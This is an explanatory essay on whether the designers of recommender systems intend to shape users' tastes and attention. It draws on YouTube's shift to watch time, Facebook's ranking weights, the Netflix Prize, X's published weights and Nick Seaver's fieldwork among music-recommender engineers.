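# Do the Designers of Recommender Systems Intend to Shape Tastes and Attention?

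## What does a recommender do, and what would it mean to intend its effects?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a service, such as the songs in a playlist, the videos on a home page or the posts in a feed. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Social media companies adopted recommenders in earnest only in the 2010s, and some have since built whole products around them. Users of the short-video app TikTok spend almost all their time in the app on a page that a recommender fills.

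Critics accuse the companies of building these systems to hook people and change their tastes. Defenders reply that engineers are trying to raise a metric, and that any effect on users' habits is a by-product. Both sides often conflate attention, meaning how long and how often people use a service, with taste, meaning what they come to like. A company might pursue attention without considering taste. The word "intend" causes as much trouble, and it is hard to apply to software without knowing where in the process people make decisions.

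### From the whole catalogue to one screen

The companies keep many details secret, but the basic design of their recommenders is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together from company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same pipeline on all the big platforms.

A recommender starts with every item on the service. Automated moderation filters remove or flag material that breaks the rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remainder, which may run to millions of items, to 500 or so that the user might want. This step has to be fast, so it relies on crude methods, such as taking recent posts from accounts the user follows or using a small model that imitates a larger one.

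The big model ranks the candidates. For each one, it estimates the probability that this user will click, like, comment, share, keep watching and so on. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to give the item a score. The software sorts the items by score, then spreads out similar ones, because six posts in a row on one news story bore people even if each scores well. It then shows the user the items at the top. Music is a partial exception. The songs in a playlist have to fit together, and perhaps for that reason, Narayanan writes, Spotify relies more on analysing the tracks and less on listeners' behaviour than the social platforms do.

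The probabilities come from past behaviour, mainly from how similar users responded to similar items. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching twenty-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves more than half a million records. Nearly all of these are implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the company reads as a sign of preference, such as a skip or a replay, rather than a rating. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views instead of thumbs-up because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

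Engagement is the industry's name for measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Companies use it as a proxy for what they really want, which might be advertising revenue, satisfied customers, or both. Those goals don't help software choose between two videos for one person, but engagement does, because a response (or the lack of one) follows every item. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, think the trouble begins when platforms look at what users do to learn what they want, because many users seem to regret the time they spend. In their view, the mistake goes deeper than any one company's incentives, so a company could sincerely try to make users happy and still fail.

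Engineers retrain the model on a log of the user's responses. This creates a feedback loop, because recommendations shape the behaviour on which the next recommendations are based. A person who is shown mostly cookery videos, for example, will have a record full of cookery. People also pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of preference than a click on the sixth, and the engineers have to correct for that.

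Designers keep changing the system, and they run an A/B test on each proposed change, giving random groups of users different versions and comparing the results. If the new version does better on the measures the company has picked, the company usually ships it. Most tests are short, because six months is too long to wait when a company makes so many changes in that time.

### Two videos and one changed weight

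Suppose a video app has two candidates left for a viewer, a lesson on repairing a bicycle and a compilation of pranks. The model has estimated the probability that this viewer will like each video, share it, and watch it for more than five minutes. The score is

weight × P(like) + weight × P(share) + weight × P(long watch)

with a separate weight for each response. All the numbers here are invented.

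| | P(like) | P(share) | P(long watch) | Score, weights 1, 5, 1 | Score, weights 1, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle lesson | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Pranks | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

With a weight of 1 on long watches, the pranks rank first. If that weight rises to 3 and everything else stays the same, including the viewer and the estimates, the lesson ranks first by a clear margin. The order flips once the weight passes 4/3.

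Now take a second viewer, who owns no bicycle and whose probability of a long watch for the lesson is 0.05 instead of 0.50. The lesson scores 0.25 under the old weights and 0.35 under the new ones, so the pranks rank above it either way. Whoever changed the weight decided how much long watches count for every viewer, but nobody decided anything about bicycles in particular.

Real weights look much like this. X, formerly Twitter, published the weights it was using in August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed them for Russian readers: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports a post has collected. X's developers added a comment to the code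 to explain this after people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the ranking without an enormous weight.

Platforms adjust these numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed when Twitter first released ranking code in 2023. Mick, a user who reads each new release, recorded the "not interested" weight in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* as −47.52 in late September 2026, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 by early December. The first two changes from the August figure are exactly ten per cent each, which suggests that someone adjusted the weight by hand, though an automated search moving in fixed steps could also have done it. Over the same months the weight of a like rose to 0.708. Since only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, the penalty has shrunk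 relative to a like, from about 86 times as large to about 79.

### Where people decide and where they don't

People usually choose the weights. They also choose the objective, which is the quantity they train or tune the system to increase, and what counts as a win in an A/B test.

Designers do not choose which video a given person gets, and they now make fewer of the decisions between setting the overall goal and picking the video. In 2010 Facebook's engineers still set by hand the weights that determined how much more a photo counted than a text post. X (2026) says in the notes to its code that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its feed, and that a model now learns relevance from each user's history. Some companies even automate the choice of weights. Thorburn and colleagues cite Google and LinkedIn for methods that search for the weights that do best on a single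 overriding measure, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). An engineer using such a method could truthfully deny that anyone had decided to favour long videos, even though somebody did decide to maximise retention.

Social media companies have also hired hundreds of psychologists. According to Narayanan, their expertise helps with the design of the app around the feed, while the ranking software is largely limited to finding patterns in behaviour. He thinks people are wrong to suspect that the ranking formula contains a theory of what hooks users. But he also says the companies deliberately rely on quick, automatic reactions, an approach they call frictionless design. A designer's theory of attention is probably easier to find in features like TikTok's swipe, which brings up the next video without asking the viewer to pick one.

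### What "intended" can mean

The managers of a hypothetical video service funded by advertising want revenue, which is their end. They set the recommender to increase watch time as a means to that end. They know that some viewers will go to bed later, but nobody at the company wants tired viewers, so the lost sleep is a foreseen side effect. Two years later, creators have worked out that the system favours long videos and are padding theirs with empty minutes, which no one at the company foresaw. Once the managers read an analyst's memo about the padding and leave the recommender's objective unchanged, the padding becomes an effect they noticed later and left in place.

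Philosophers mostly count ends and means as intended and side effects as unintended. It is hard to tell a means from a side effect when the people responsible would rather call it a side effect. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) has the most usable test. Bratman imagines two bomber pilots whose bombs will kill the children in a school. The first wants to kill them in order to terrify the enemy into surrender. The second wants to destroy the munitions factory next door and knows that the children will die. If someone moves the children out beforehand, the first pilot must find another way to spread terror, while the second flies on as planned. On this account, a person who intends an effect works out how to bring it about, rules out options that would get in its way, and changes course if the plan seems to be failing. People don't do these things for the sake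 of effects they merely foresee.

The test suits recommenders unusually well because companies that run A/B tests routinely change course. If a company drops a new version because it lowers watch time, the company plans around watch time. If no one at the company would respond whether viewers' tastes narrowed or stopped narrowing, the change in taste is at most a side effect. But the test depends on what people would have done, which outsiders seldom know without a document or a witness.

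Some effects are also too closely tied to the means for anyone to call them unintended, a problem that Philippa Foot raised in 1967. An extra hour of viewing is an hour less of something else, so a company that seeks the extra hour can't very well say that it only foresaw that viewers would give something up. Lost sleep is less closely tied to the means, since viewers might have given up an hour of television instead.

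The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) is the usual starting point for thinking about effects that nobody foresaw. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that the people acting did not expect. The causes he gave include ignorance and the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again. Another, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people can want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow from the same act. Short A/B tests come close to making this neglect routine, because they measure only short-term results. Facebook found that showing more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, and it learned this only because it ran that test for so long.

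Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, which are different from unintended ones. The lost sleep in the example of the invented video service is unintended by Bratman's test but fully anticipated. So a company that calls an effect unintended has not denied knowing about it. Merton was also wary of purposes that people announce after the event, and retold the joke about a thrown rider who claims he was getting off the horse anyway. Companies have a reason to do the reverse and describe an intended effect as an accident.

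The padded videos are harder to classify. Once the managers have read the memo, keeping the system running is a new choice, and they at least foresee the padding. It remains a side effect if they leave it alone because a fix would be a nuisance. But if their reason is that padded videos carry more advertisements, and they would oppose a fix for that reason, the padding has become a means, even though no one planned it.

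### Whose intention, and about what

A company and its employees can have different intentions. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, notes that companies reward product teams for showing short-term gains in usage. An engineer on such a team may increase the time people spend on a platform because a good review depends on it, and have no opinion on whether they ought to spend more time there. The company's intentions show in what it measures, pays for and ships, and it can have them even if hardly any employee shares them. The algorithm, at least in the pipeline described above, has an objective only in the mathematical sense, though researchers disagree about whether systems that plan further ahead could come to pursue ends of their own.

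Attention is also easier to target than taste, because the log records it directly as minutes and visits. A change in taste is a change in what a person wants, and the log alone isn't enough to distinguish it from a change in what the person knows about or is offered. A listener who plays Ethiopian jazz every evening after a playlist included some may have acquired a new taste, or may have had the taste for years without coming across the music. The play counts would look the same in both cases. A company that wanted to change people's tastes would therefore have to do extra work to find out whether it had succeeded, and that kind of work tends to leave records.

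Facebook's feed after 2018 shows how much the answers can differ. That year the company introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted interactions such as likes, comments and reshares, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. The stated goal was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Narayanan reconstructs what happened next, partly from documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, presumably to find posts that might go viral and spread them further. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Early in 2021 it used surveys of users to train a model to demote posts "bad for the world". The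 first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one.

That last step is close to a textbook case for Bratman's test, because visits fell and the company changed course to get them back. So Facebook, as a company, intended to attract attention. A defender could answer that Facebook used visits only to gauge whether people found the feed worthwhile, and that its real aim was satisfaction. We would need a case where visits fell while satisfaction rose to tell which aim it had.

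The sense in which Facebook "intended" the spread of divisive posts changed over time. Facebook seems not to have foreseen it when it set the weights in 2018, but that soon stopped being an excuse. That same year, Mark Zuckerberg wrote, in a note that Moehring and colleagues quote, that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules. By 2021 the company knew about the harm and tolerated some of it because removing more reduced visits. An engineer who set the reshare weight may have wanted posts to go viral and been dismayed by which ones did. The ranking model could represent outrage only as a pattern that helped predict comments and reshares.

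Nothing in this history shows that anyone at Facebook tried to give users a greater taste for quarrels, and the engagement figures can't show that users developed one. Zuckerberg's note suggests that many did not, since he wrote that people engaged more with such posts "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

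## How did holding attention become the goal?

Researchers built the first recommenders in the mid-1990s because people had too much to read and listen to. GroupLens predicted which posts on Usenet discussion boards a reader would find worthwhile, and Ringo, from the MIT Media Lab, suggested musicians whom listeners with similar tastes had rated highly. Both were research projects, and the researchers had nothing to gain from keeping people at a screen.

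Twenty years later the industry judged recommenders largely by how well they held people's attention. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018), which draws on fieldwork among developers of music recommenders, calls the new measures captivation metrics. They include daily active users and "dwell time", the length of a single visit. Companies arrived at these metrics by changing what they measured several times, mostly for respectable reasons.

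### Predicting ratings

If a recommender is supposed to know what people will like, the obvious test is to compare its predictions with the ratings that people go on to give. The standard measure was root mean square error, or RMSE. For n ratings it is

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² ]

Suppose a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films, and the viewer gives them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are −1, 0 and 2, and their squares are 1, 0 and 4. The average of the squares is 5/3, and its square root is about 1.29 stars. A lower score is better, and squaring makes a two-star mistake count four times as much as a one-star mistake. The formula does not measure whether the viewer would have picked any of these films or watched them to the end.

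Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, made RMSE famous. In 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could cut the error of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%, and it released about 100 million ratings for competitors to use. Thousands of teams competed to beat Cinematch's RMSE of 0.9525 on the test ratings. In September 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%, or about a tenth of a star.

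Netflix used some of the work it had paid for, though people often say it used none. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) gives the company's side. After the first year, the leading team had achieved an improvement of 8.43% with a blend of 107 algorithms that took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix took the two best algorithms, which together reduced the error to 0.88, reworked them to handle 5 billion ratings, and put them into service. Those two provided about three quarters of the eventual winner's gain. Netflix left the winner's blend of hundreds of models unused because the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

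Another reason, according to Amatriain, is that Netflix had by then moved on from predicting ratings. He calls RMSE a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than the quality of the recommendations. So Netflix seems never to have mistaken RMSE for the goal, and it dropped RMSE when it had a more useful measure.

### Why ratings lost their hold

In experiments, people often gave the same item different ratings at different times. If someone gives a film 4 stars on a good day and 3 on a bad one, the best possible prediction is 3.5, which is still half a star off each time. Researchers called this limit on accuracy the "magic barrier". According to Amatriain, it was fairly close to the target Netflix had set, which may be why the last small improvements needed to win the prize took so much effort.

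Seaver cites studies that surveyed users and found that, beyond a certain point, satisfaction no longer rose as prediction error (RMSE) fell. This can happen because a system can score well by correctly predicting five stars for films that the viewer would have found anyway. By 2012 the organisers of a workshop at RecSys, the field's international conference, were reporting a general consensus that RMSE was a poor proxy for satisfaction. Two years later Seaver watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering present a slide with an enormous "RMSE" crossed out.

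Streaming had meanwhile given Netflix a log of what each member watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations the member passed over. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that when the company posted discs, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the film at all. Streaming also gave Netflix less time to make a good suggestion. A typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, and the risk that they will give up on the service then rises substantially.

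The logs were implicit feedback, and there was a serious technical case for preferring them to ratings. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace it to a 2008 paper by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, two of whom were on the team that later won the Netflix Prize. Logs are more plentiful than ratings, and they avoid the problem of comparing one person's three stars with another's. The 2008 method treated watching a programme as a sign that the person liked it, and trusted that sign more the more they had watched. Its weakness is that someone who hasn't watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and someone who left it running to the end may have been asleep.

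Developers nonetheless came to trust what people did over what they said, a habit Seaver traces to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies behaviour and sets aside self-reports. Netflix had some reason to do this, since Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that customers ask for as much choice as possible but that a few compelling options, simply presented, work better.

A/B testing also pushed companies toward holding attention as the goal. Once they were testing changes weekly or even daily, they needed an outcome they could record for everybody in the test. Many people never rate anything, but a company can record whether each person comes back.

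Developers came to treat users returning to a service as a sign that they liked it, just as they treated replaying a song as a sign that a listener liked the song. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2012 that they now focused on members' enjoyment, which they measured by how much time people spent watching and how long they kept paying. Seaver thinks that treating retention as satisfaction also reduced conflict inside companies. Developers often told him that they wanted to help users while the business side wanted to capture them, and both groups could believe they were succeeding when retention was high.

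Gomez-Uribe and Hunt make the best case for holding attention as a goal. In 2015 Netflix's revenue came entirely from subscriptions that members could cancel at any time, so they considered maximising revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value that members got. But retention hardly changes. To detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point when about half the members in a test have stayed, Netflix needs roughly 2 million people in each group. So it also relies on hours viewed, which correlate with retention. However, people who love a service will both watch more and stay longer, which would produce the correlation even if increasing the hours benefited nobody. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt themselves say that hours give "far too much credit" to long series.

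"The Netflix Recommender System" (2015) reports that when a new version improves retention but not viewing, the company tends to assume the result is chance and runs the test again. This is statistically sensible, because the gain usually fails to repeat. But a change that left people more content with fewer hours of viewing would produce the same first result, and it would have to improve retention again in a second test. Netflix has also sold advertising since 2022, which gives it a direct interest in viewing hours that the 2015 argument did not have to address.

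### From clicks to hours at YouTube

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team valued video views above everything else and had set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply. But in a 2015 interview, Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Goodrow said people were hopping from video to video because the titles and pictures promised things that the videos didn't deliver. A viewer looking for footage of a fight would click on an image of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the punch, and the click would still count as a success.

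In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that, other things being equal, their goal should be to increase watch time. The email appears in John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*, which *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* summarises. Goodrow needed six months to win the argument. On 15 March 2012 YouTube changed its suggestions to favour watch time, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Later that year YouTube made the same change to its search results and described the effect as "less clicking, more watching".

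Suppose that 20% of the people who see the punch thumbnail click on it, and that they watch for half a minute on average. Each showing then yields 0.1 minutes of viewing. Only 8% click on the real footage, but they watch for five minutes on average, so each showing yields 0.4 minutes. A system that maximises clicks will favour the video of the man in his living room, while one that maximises watch time will favour the footage of the fight.

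YouTube gave both this explanation, based on what viewers want, and a commercial one at the time. In a 2012 post for creators, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it wrote that more viewing signalled that people were happier with what they had found, and that it opened up "more opportunities to generate revenue for our partners". The post began by comparing YouTube with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day, and said that YouTube had a lot of growing to do before it became "the most important media in more people's lives". Business Insider's article adds that the longer people stay, the more advertisements they see. Gamba and colleagues point out that the two explanations can both be true, although they lead to different views of whose interests the measure mainly served.

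Misleading thumbnails explain only part of what YouTube did. It could have dealt with them by penalising videos that people abandon, or by measuring what share of each video people watch. Some creators assumed it was measuring this share and made their videos shorter. In the 2012 post, YouTube told them this wouldn't help, because "we are actually optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session". If two equally honest videos each hold viewers for five minutes, but viewers usually close the site after the first and carry on for another twenty minutes after the second, a system with this objective will favour the second.

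In the autumn of 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of raising viewing about tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* put that at about 20% of all the time people spent watching television. Meta also set targets for time spent. A company that only wanted to stop people from clicking on rubbish would not need a target for total viewing time. YouTube planned around its target for four years, so by Bratman's test it intended to hold more attention, whatever it wanted the attention for.

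Shishir Mehrotra, the executive who led the change of metric, later questioned the goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. In *How to find — and keep — true North*, an episode of the business podcast Masters of Scale, he praised it as something a whole company could understand and rally round, but said its "obvious flaw" was the question of whether it is good for people to watch that much YouTube. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, liked the goal for similar practical reasons. MediaPost quotes her as saying that "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people". YouTube reached the target in October 2016. Goodrow (2017) announced it in *You know what's cool?*, writing that the milestone "represents the enjoyment" of all the videos people watched.

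The 20% fall in views suggests that YouTube wasn't only looking for the quickest route to revenue. Outsiders judged the company by its views, and some creators lost much of their income when views fell. One called Goodrow to say he would have to go back to work. But insiders don't seem to have seen the two explanations as competing. In Doerr's telling, longer viewing meant a more satisfied audience, which would bring in advertising and more creators, in a "virtuous cycle". As long as they believed that, they didn't have to choose between satisfying viewers and making money.

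On taste, Goodrow told Business Insider that YouTube started from the premise that for every person there are 100 hours of YouTube they would love to watch, and that "the content is already there". On that premise, the job is to find videos that match people's existing tastes. Watch time doesn't measure whether watching those videos changes their tastes.

### What the systems aim at now

YouTube came to doubt that more watch time meant more value to viewers. A spokeswoman said the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged partly from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*). The article also reports two new internal metrics. One was "quality watch time", which YouTube had not finished defining. The other was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments.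 So YouTube was adding a broader measure of attention at about the same time as it was looking for a better measure of value. It uses such metrics as targets for most of its decisions, including how it pays its staff.

Goodrow gave a fuller account in YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. He admits to having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and says the company doesn't want viewers to regret their time. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their viewing as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never see or answer a survey, so a model predicts how they would have answered, and engineers hold back some of the real answers to check its accuracy. This is nearly the same problem as predicting ratings for the Netflix Prize, and the ratings are presumably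 just as inconsistent, but YouTube still measures watch time and uses the predicted stars to decide which minutes to count.

Satisfaction has limits as a goal. YouTube concedes in the post that a viewer may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, had made a similar point to Bergen and Shaw about channels with extreme politics, whose loyal viewers click "like" and rate them highly in surveys. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge samples of videos and trains software on their judgements, which can override everything viewers do or say. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction is the most important thing for the recommender "after responsibility".

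The other big platforms have made some similar changes. Jonathan Stray of Berkeley and Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, helped run a workshop with people from eight platforms and described its findings to Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Stray estimates that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Companies now commonly ask users whether they want more posts of a certain kind, or what they thought of a video, and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. They also collect quick complaints, such as a tap on the small cross that removes a post from a feed. Only 1 or 2% of users touch most of the controls platforms offer, but many more use the cross because it is on every post. X's heavy penalties for "not interested" and for reports use the same kind of signal. Even so, Iyer said that the dominant terms in ranking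 "are still engagement, have always been engagement".

The evidence that companies give for these extra signals is mostly about attention. In 2019 Facebook experimentally removed its quality scores, such as its predictions of clickbait, and people eventually used the platform less. Iyer said that the benefit of keeping the scores took two years to show, which makes them hard to justify to managers who focus on quarterly results. YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months. These results are good for everybody, but they don't show what a company does when a better feed reduces visits, as Facebook's demotion of posts "bad for the world" did.

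More recent statements are similarly mixed. In 2025 YouTube's Todd Beaupré said the company was trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, though Search Engine Journal, reporting his remarks, notes that click-through rate and watch time remain important. Netflix says on its help page that its recommendations take account of "how long you enjoyed a Netflix title", meaning how long the customer watched. The page lists the system's inputs but not what the system is designed to increase.

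YouTube has published nothing comparable to X's list of weights, and Goodrow wrote in 2021 that the importance of each signal varies by viewer. Outsiders therefore know that survey answers affect recommendations, but not how much watch time YouTube would give up to improve those answers.

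## What do the people who build recommenders say they are trying to do?

Executives like YouTube's Cristos Goodrow speak for their companies, and they know that creators, advertisers and regulators are listening. Engineers may talk more freely in casual conversation. Nick Seaver, the anthropologist who coined the term "captivation metrics", did fieldwork among people who built music recommenders in the United States between 2011 and 2016. This research led to his doctorate and then to his book *Computing Taste* (2022).

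### An intern at Whisper

Companies rarely let outsiders watch them work. Seaver blames the lawyers more than the engineers. He told Sugarman in the podcast episode *Slaps Roof of Algorithm* that the lawyers worried about what might get out. So he started with research conferences, where he kept meeting the same people, and interviewed some of them repeatedly over several years. He also went to music hackathons and lived for a while in New York and San Francisco.

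A man Seaver knew from the conferences eventually invited him to study his company, which Seaver calls Whisper. Seaver spent three months there as an intern, sitting in on meetings, reading the chat channels and interviewing everyone he could. He told Robin (2021), in *Cracking Algorithmic Recommendation with Nick Seaver*, that most of his in-depth work dates from 2014.

Getting in solved less than Seaver had hoped, because he still met barriers inside, and colleagues kept secrets from one another. But he wanted to know how people in this line of work understood taste, listeners and their own jobs, not the weights in a formula, which might change the next day. It helped to know people for a long time, because in first interviews they tended to repeat what they had told journalists.

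### Mike wants you hooked

"Mike", the chief scientist of a personalised radio company that Seaver calls "Willow", told Seaver that his job was to make sure the music was awesome. Mike had joined the company as an intern and was its first engineer. Fifteen years later, he ran "teams of teams".

A listener types in an artist's name and Willow plays an endless stream of similar music. Dozens of smaller algorithms each handle one signal, such as the sound of a song or how often the listener clicks, and a master algorithm combines their results to pick the next song. Willow can tell which listeners want music close to the artist they asked for and which like to hear music further afield. It also adjusts how much a skip counts for each listener, because some people skip often and others hardly touch the app.

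None of this works for new users, who have no record yet. Engineers call this the cold start problem. "Get them addicted," Mike said of a listener's first week. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked." He said Willow plays these listeners hits that people are sure to love, rather than subtler choices, so that they come back.

By Bratman's test, Mike intends to hold attention. He boasted that Willow had measured how every change affected listening and retention, and he would presumably play newcomers something else if hits stopped bringing them back. His plan for taste is much more modest. The first week relies on tastes people already have, and a company that wanted to change newcomers' tastes would be unlikely to start with songs everybody loves.

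Mike also said that he was working in his listeners' interest, and Seaver heard no irony in it. Mike has a decent argument in the cold start problem, since Willow can't tailor its music to people until they have stayed long enough to build up a listening history. He has to hook them before he can serve them well. But more data nearly always helps a little, so the same argument would justify holding on to listeners in their second year as well as their first week.

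It also helped that developers, like those at Netflix, took retention as a sign of satisfaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Willow tests a new version and 66 of every 100 new listeners are still listening after a month, compared with 60 under the old one. A developer who wants to help people concludes that six more of them enjoyed the music, while a manager who wants to capture them counts six more customers. Both agree to ship it and have no reason to discuss why. They would discover that they wanted different things only if another version made listeners happier but kept fewer of them, and a company that measures happiness by retention can't detect that result.

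Seaver doesn't dismiss this as self-deception, because people enjoy being captivated. Someone who spends an afternoon listening to a good playlist may be both captivated and satisfied. In the book review *Nick Seaver, Computing Taste*, Huang (2024) takes the book to show that the developers cared about users and were also "acutely aware" that their algorithms were designed to maximise engagement. Many hoped these aims didn't conflict. Seaver told Gupta in *The Tensions of Tech* that, in theory, a recommender would help listeners find music, artists find listeners, and the boss find new users.

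### People who care about music and people who don't

The engineers first distinguished listeners by what Seaver calls avidity, meaning how enthusiastic someone is about music and so how much effort they will put into finding it, rather than by age, sex or another demographic category. In *How Technology Shapes Our Tastes*, Kommers introduces an interview with Seaver by describing the pyramid the engineers pictured. The "musically indifferent" majority are at the bottom, followed by casual listeners, engaged listeners and, at the top, the "musical savant".

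Listeners the industry calls "lean-back" want to press play and forget about it, so for them an odd song is a failure. "Lean-forward" listeners are looking for music and will put up with some bad songs to find a good one. The same playlist could therefore be excellent for one person and useless for another.

The engineers thought that they were mostly lean-forward listeners themselves, but that most of the money would come from lean-back listeners. Peter, an informant, said that lean-back listeners made up most of the market and needed the most help, and that capturing them could bring in "the big bucks". Oliver, an engineer, complained in cruder terms that it was hard to recommend bad music to people who wanted bad music. He clearly had views about what people ought to like, but he accepted that the right test of his work was whether it suited the listener, so he thought he should set his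 own taste aside.

In the 1990s, Ringo's designers expected music lovers who would happily rate long lists of artists. By the 2010s, according to Seaver's talk summary *Overwhelmed, Alone, and Uncool*, the typical imagined user was no longer an enthusiast. Seaver told the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2024) that the industry had turned to less enthusiastic listeners to get them to listen more. That is an aim about attention but not necessarily about taste, because a person can play music for three extra hours a day while cooking and care about it no more than before.

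Some developers disliked the pyramid because it sorted people into boxes, which they believed recommenders should free people from. So they began to speak of lean-forward and lean-back situations. Seaver explained to Jerzak, a musicologist, that somebody who searches for new bands in the evening may want the music to just play at the gym. But the software then has to detect who is at the gym, so the developers' reluctance to pigeonhole listeners became a reason to collect more data about where listeners were and what they were doing.

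Developers were proud of ignoring demographics. When a colleague asked whether race could improve the recommendations, they were wary of anything that looked like racial profiling. But listening habits partly follow racial lines, so a system trained on those habits can reproduce the categories its makers left out. Seaver told Robin that these developers saw themselves as the good guys and wanted to make good decisions, though that didn't mean they always did.

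### No theory of taste

At the start of his research, Seaver expected each method to rest on a theory. An engineer who believed that people like songs for their sound would analyse audio, and one who believed that people copy their friends would look for data on friendships. He asked everyone he interviewed why people like the music they like, and they usually laughed and said something like "Who knows?"

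The designers thought the answer might differ from person to person and from one hour to the next, so they wanted a system that would work whatever the answer was. In practice, this meant collecting every signal they could, since any of them might be useful.

People who have no idea why anyone likes a song would struggle to change musical tastes on purpose. This is some evidence that engineers don't plan to shape taste, but it is limited because a company with A/B tests can find out what works without knowing why. If it ever chose a change in taste as its goal, it could get there by trial and error. The developers' own accounts of their goals are better evidence. In Matt's interview *Computing Taste* (2022), which shares the book's title, Seaver said that none of the developers would have described the job as giving people desires they hadn't had before, and that they "wanted to help people."

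Even so, they hoped that listeners would "break out of their boxes" and come to love music they would never have looked for. A critic could call that creating a desire, while the developers would call it discovery, assuming the listeners were always going to like the music and only needed to hear it. This is the Ethiopian jazz problem again, and the developers' sincerity doesn't solve it, because they couldn't tell whether the listeners already had the taste either.

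Their own tastes got into the software more directly. An engineer who had changed a playlist algorithm would type in a favourite artist and see whether the results made sense. Engineers called this a sniff test, and by Seaver's rough estimate they did it a hundred times for every test on a user. It only works with familiar music. Seaver learned this when he volunteered at a conference to score how similar pairs of clips were. He could judge classic rock, but with rap he knew there were important regional differences that he couldn't hear. If most of the people doing the checking are young American men who like indie bands, the recommender will probably end up better at recommending indie bands, even if nobody intends it.

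### Gardeners

Nearly all the people Seaver met said they cared deeply about music and described their work as a way to support musicians and listeners. For some, care was most of the job. Seaver's *Care and Scale* (2021) describes "Ellie", who ran the quality assurance team at Whisper and called herself a data gardener. Her team looked for sudden jumps in artists' popularity scores, which might be errors, and ran artists through new algorithms to check whether the results made sense. The strangest cases went to her.

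Brian Whitman, one of the few people the article identifies by their real name, co-founded The Echo Nest, which supplied recommendations to most American streaming companies until Spotify bought it in 2014. When Seaver interviewed him in 2018, he was still annoyed that reporters had portrayed companies like his as the machine side of a contest between man and machine. He said care had meant never showing anything bad just because the computer recommended it.

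This care is about whether the playlist is good. It doesn't extend to how many hours people should spend listening or, as Seaver points out, to what musicians earn. Teams responsible for quality or ethics also tend to have less money and lower status than those responsible for growth, and when their aims conflict, he writes, the growth teams usually win.

The makers described their control as limited, calling themselves gardeners, farmers and park rangers. Critics tend to hear this as an excuse, as if the data had simply grown that way. Seaver thinks the comparison is more honest than that, because a gardener is partly responsible for how a garden turns out. The designer of Spotify's genre system knew that he had made arbitrary choices and could make different ones, but also that he couldn't make the listening data come out however he liked. If Seaver is right, the metaphor only partly excuses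 the makers. They aren't to blame for what they can't control, but they did make design choices and can see when the effects spread to others.

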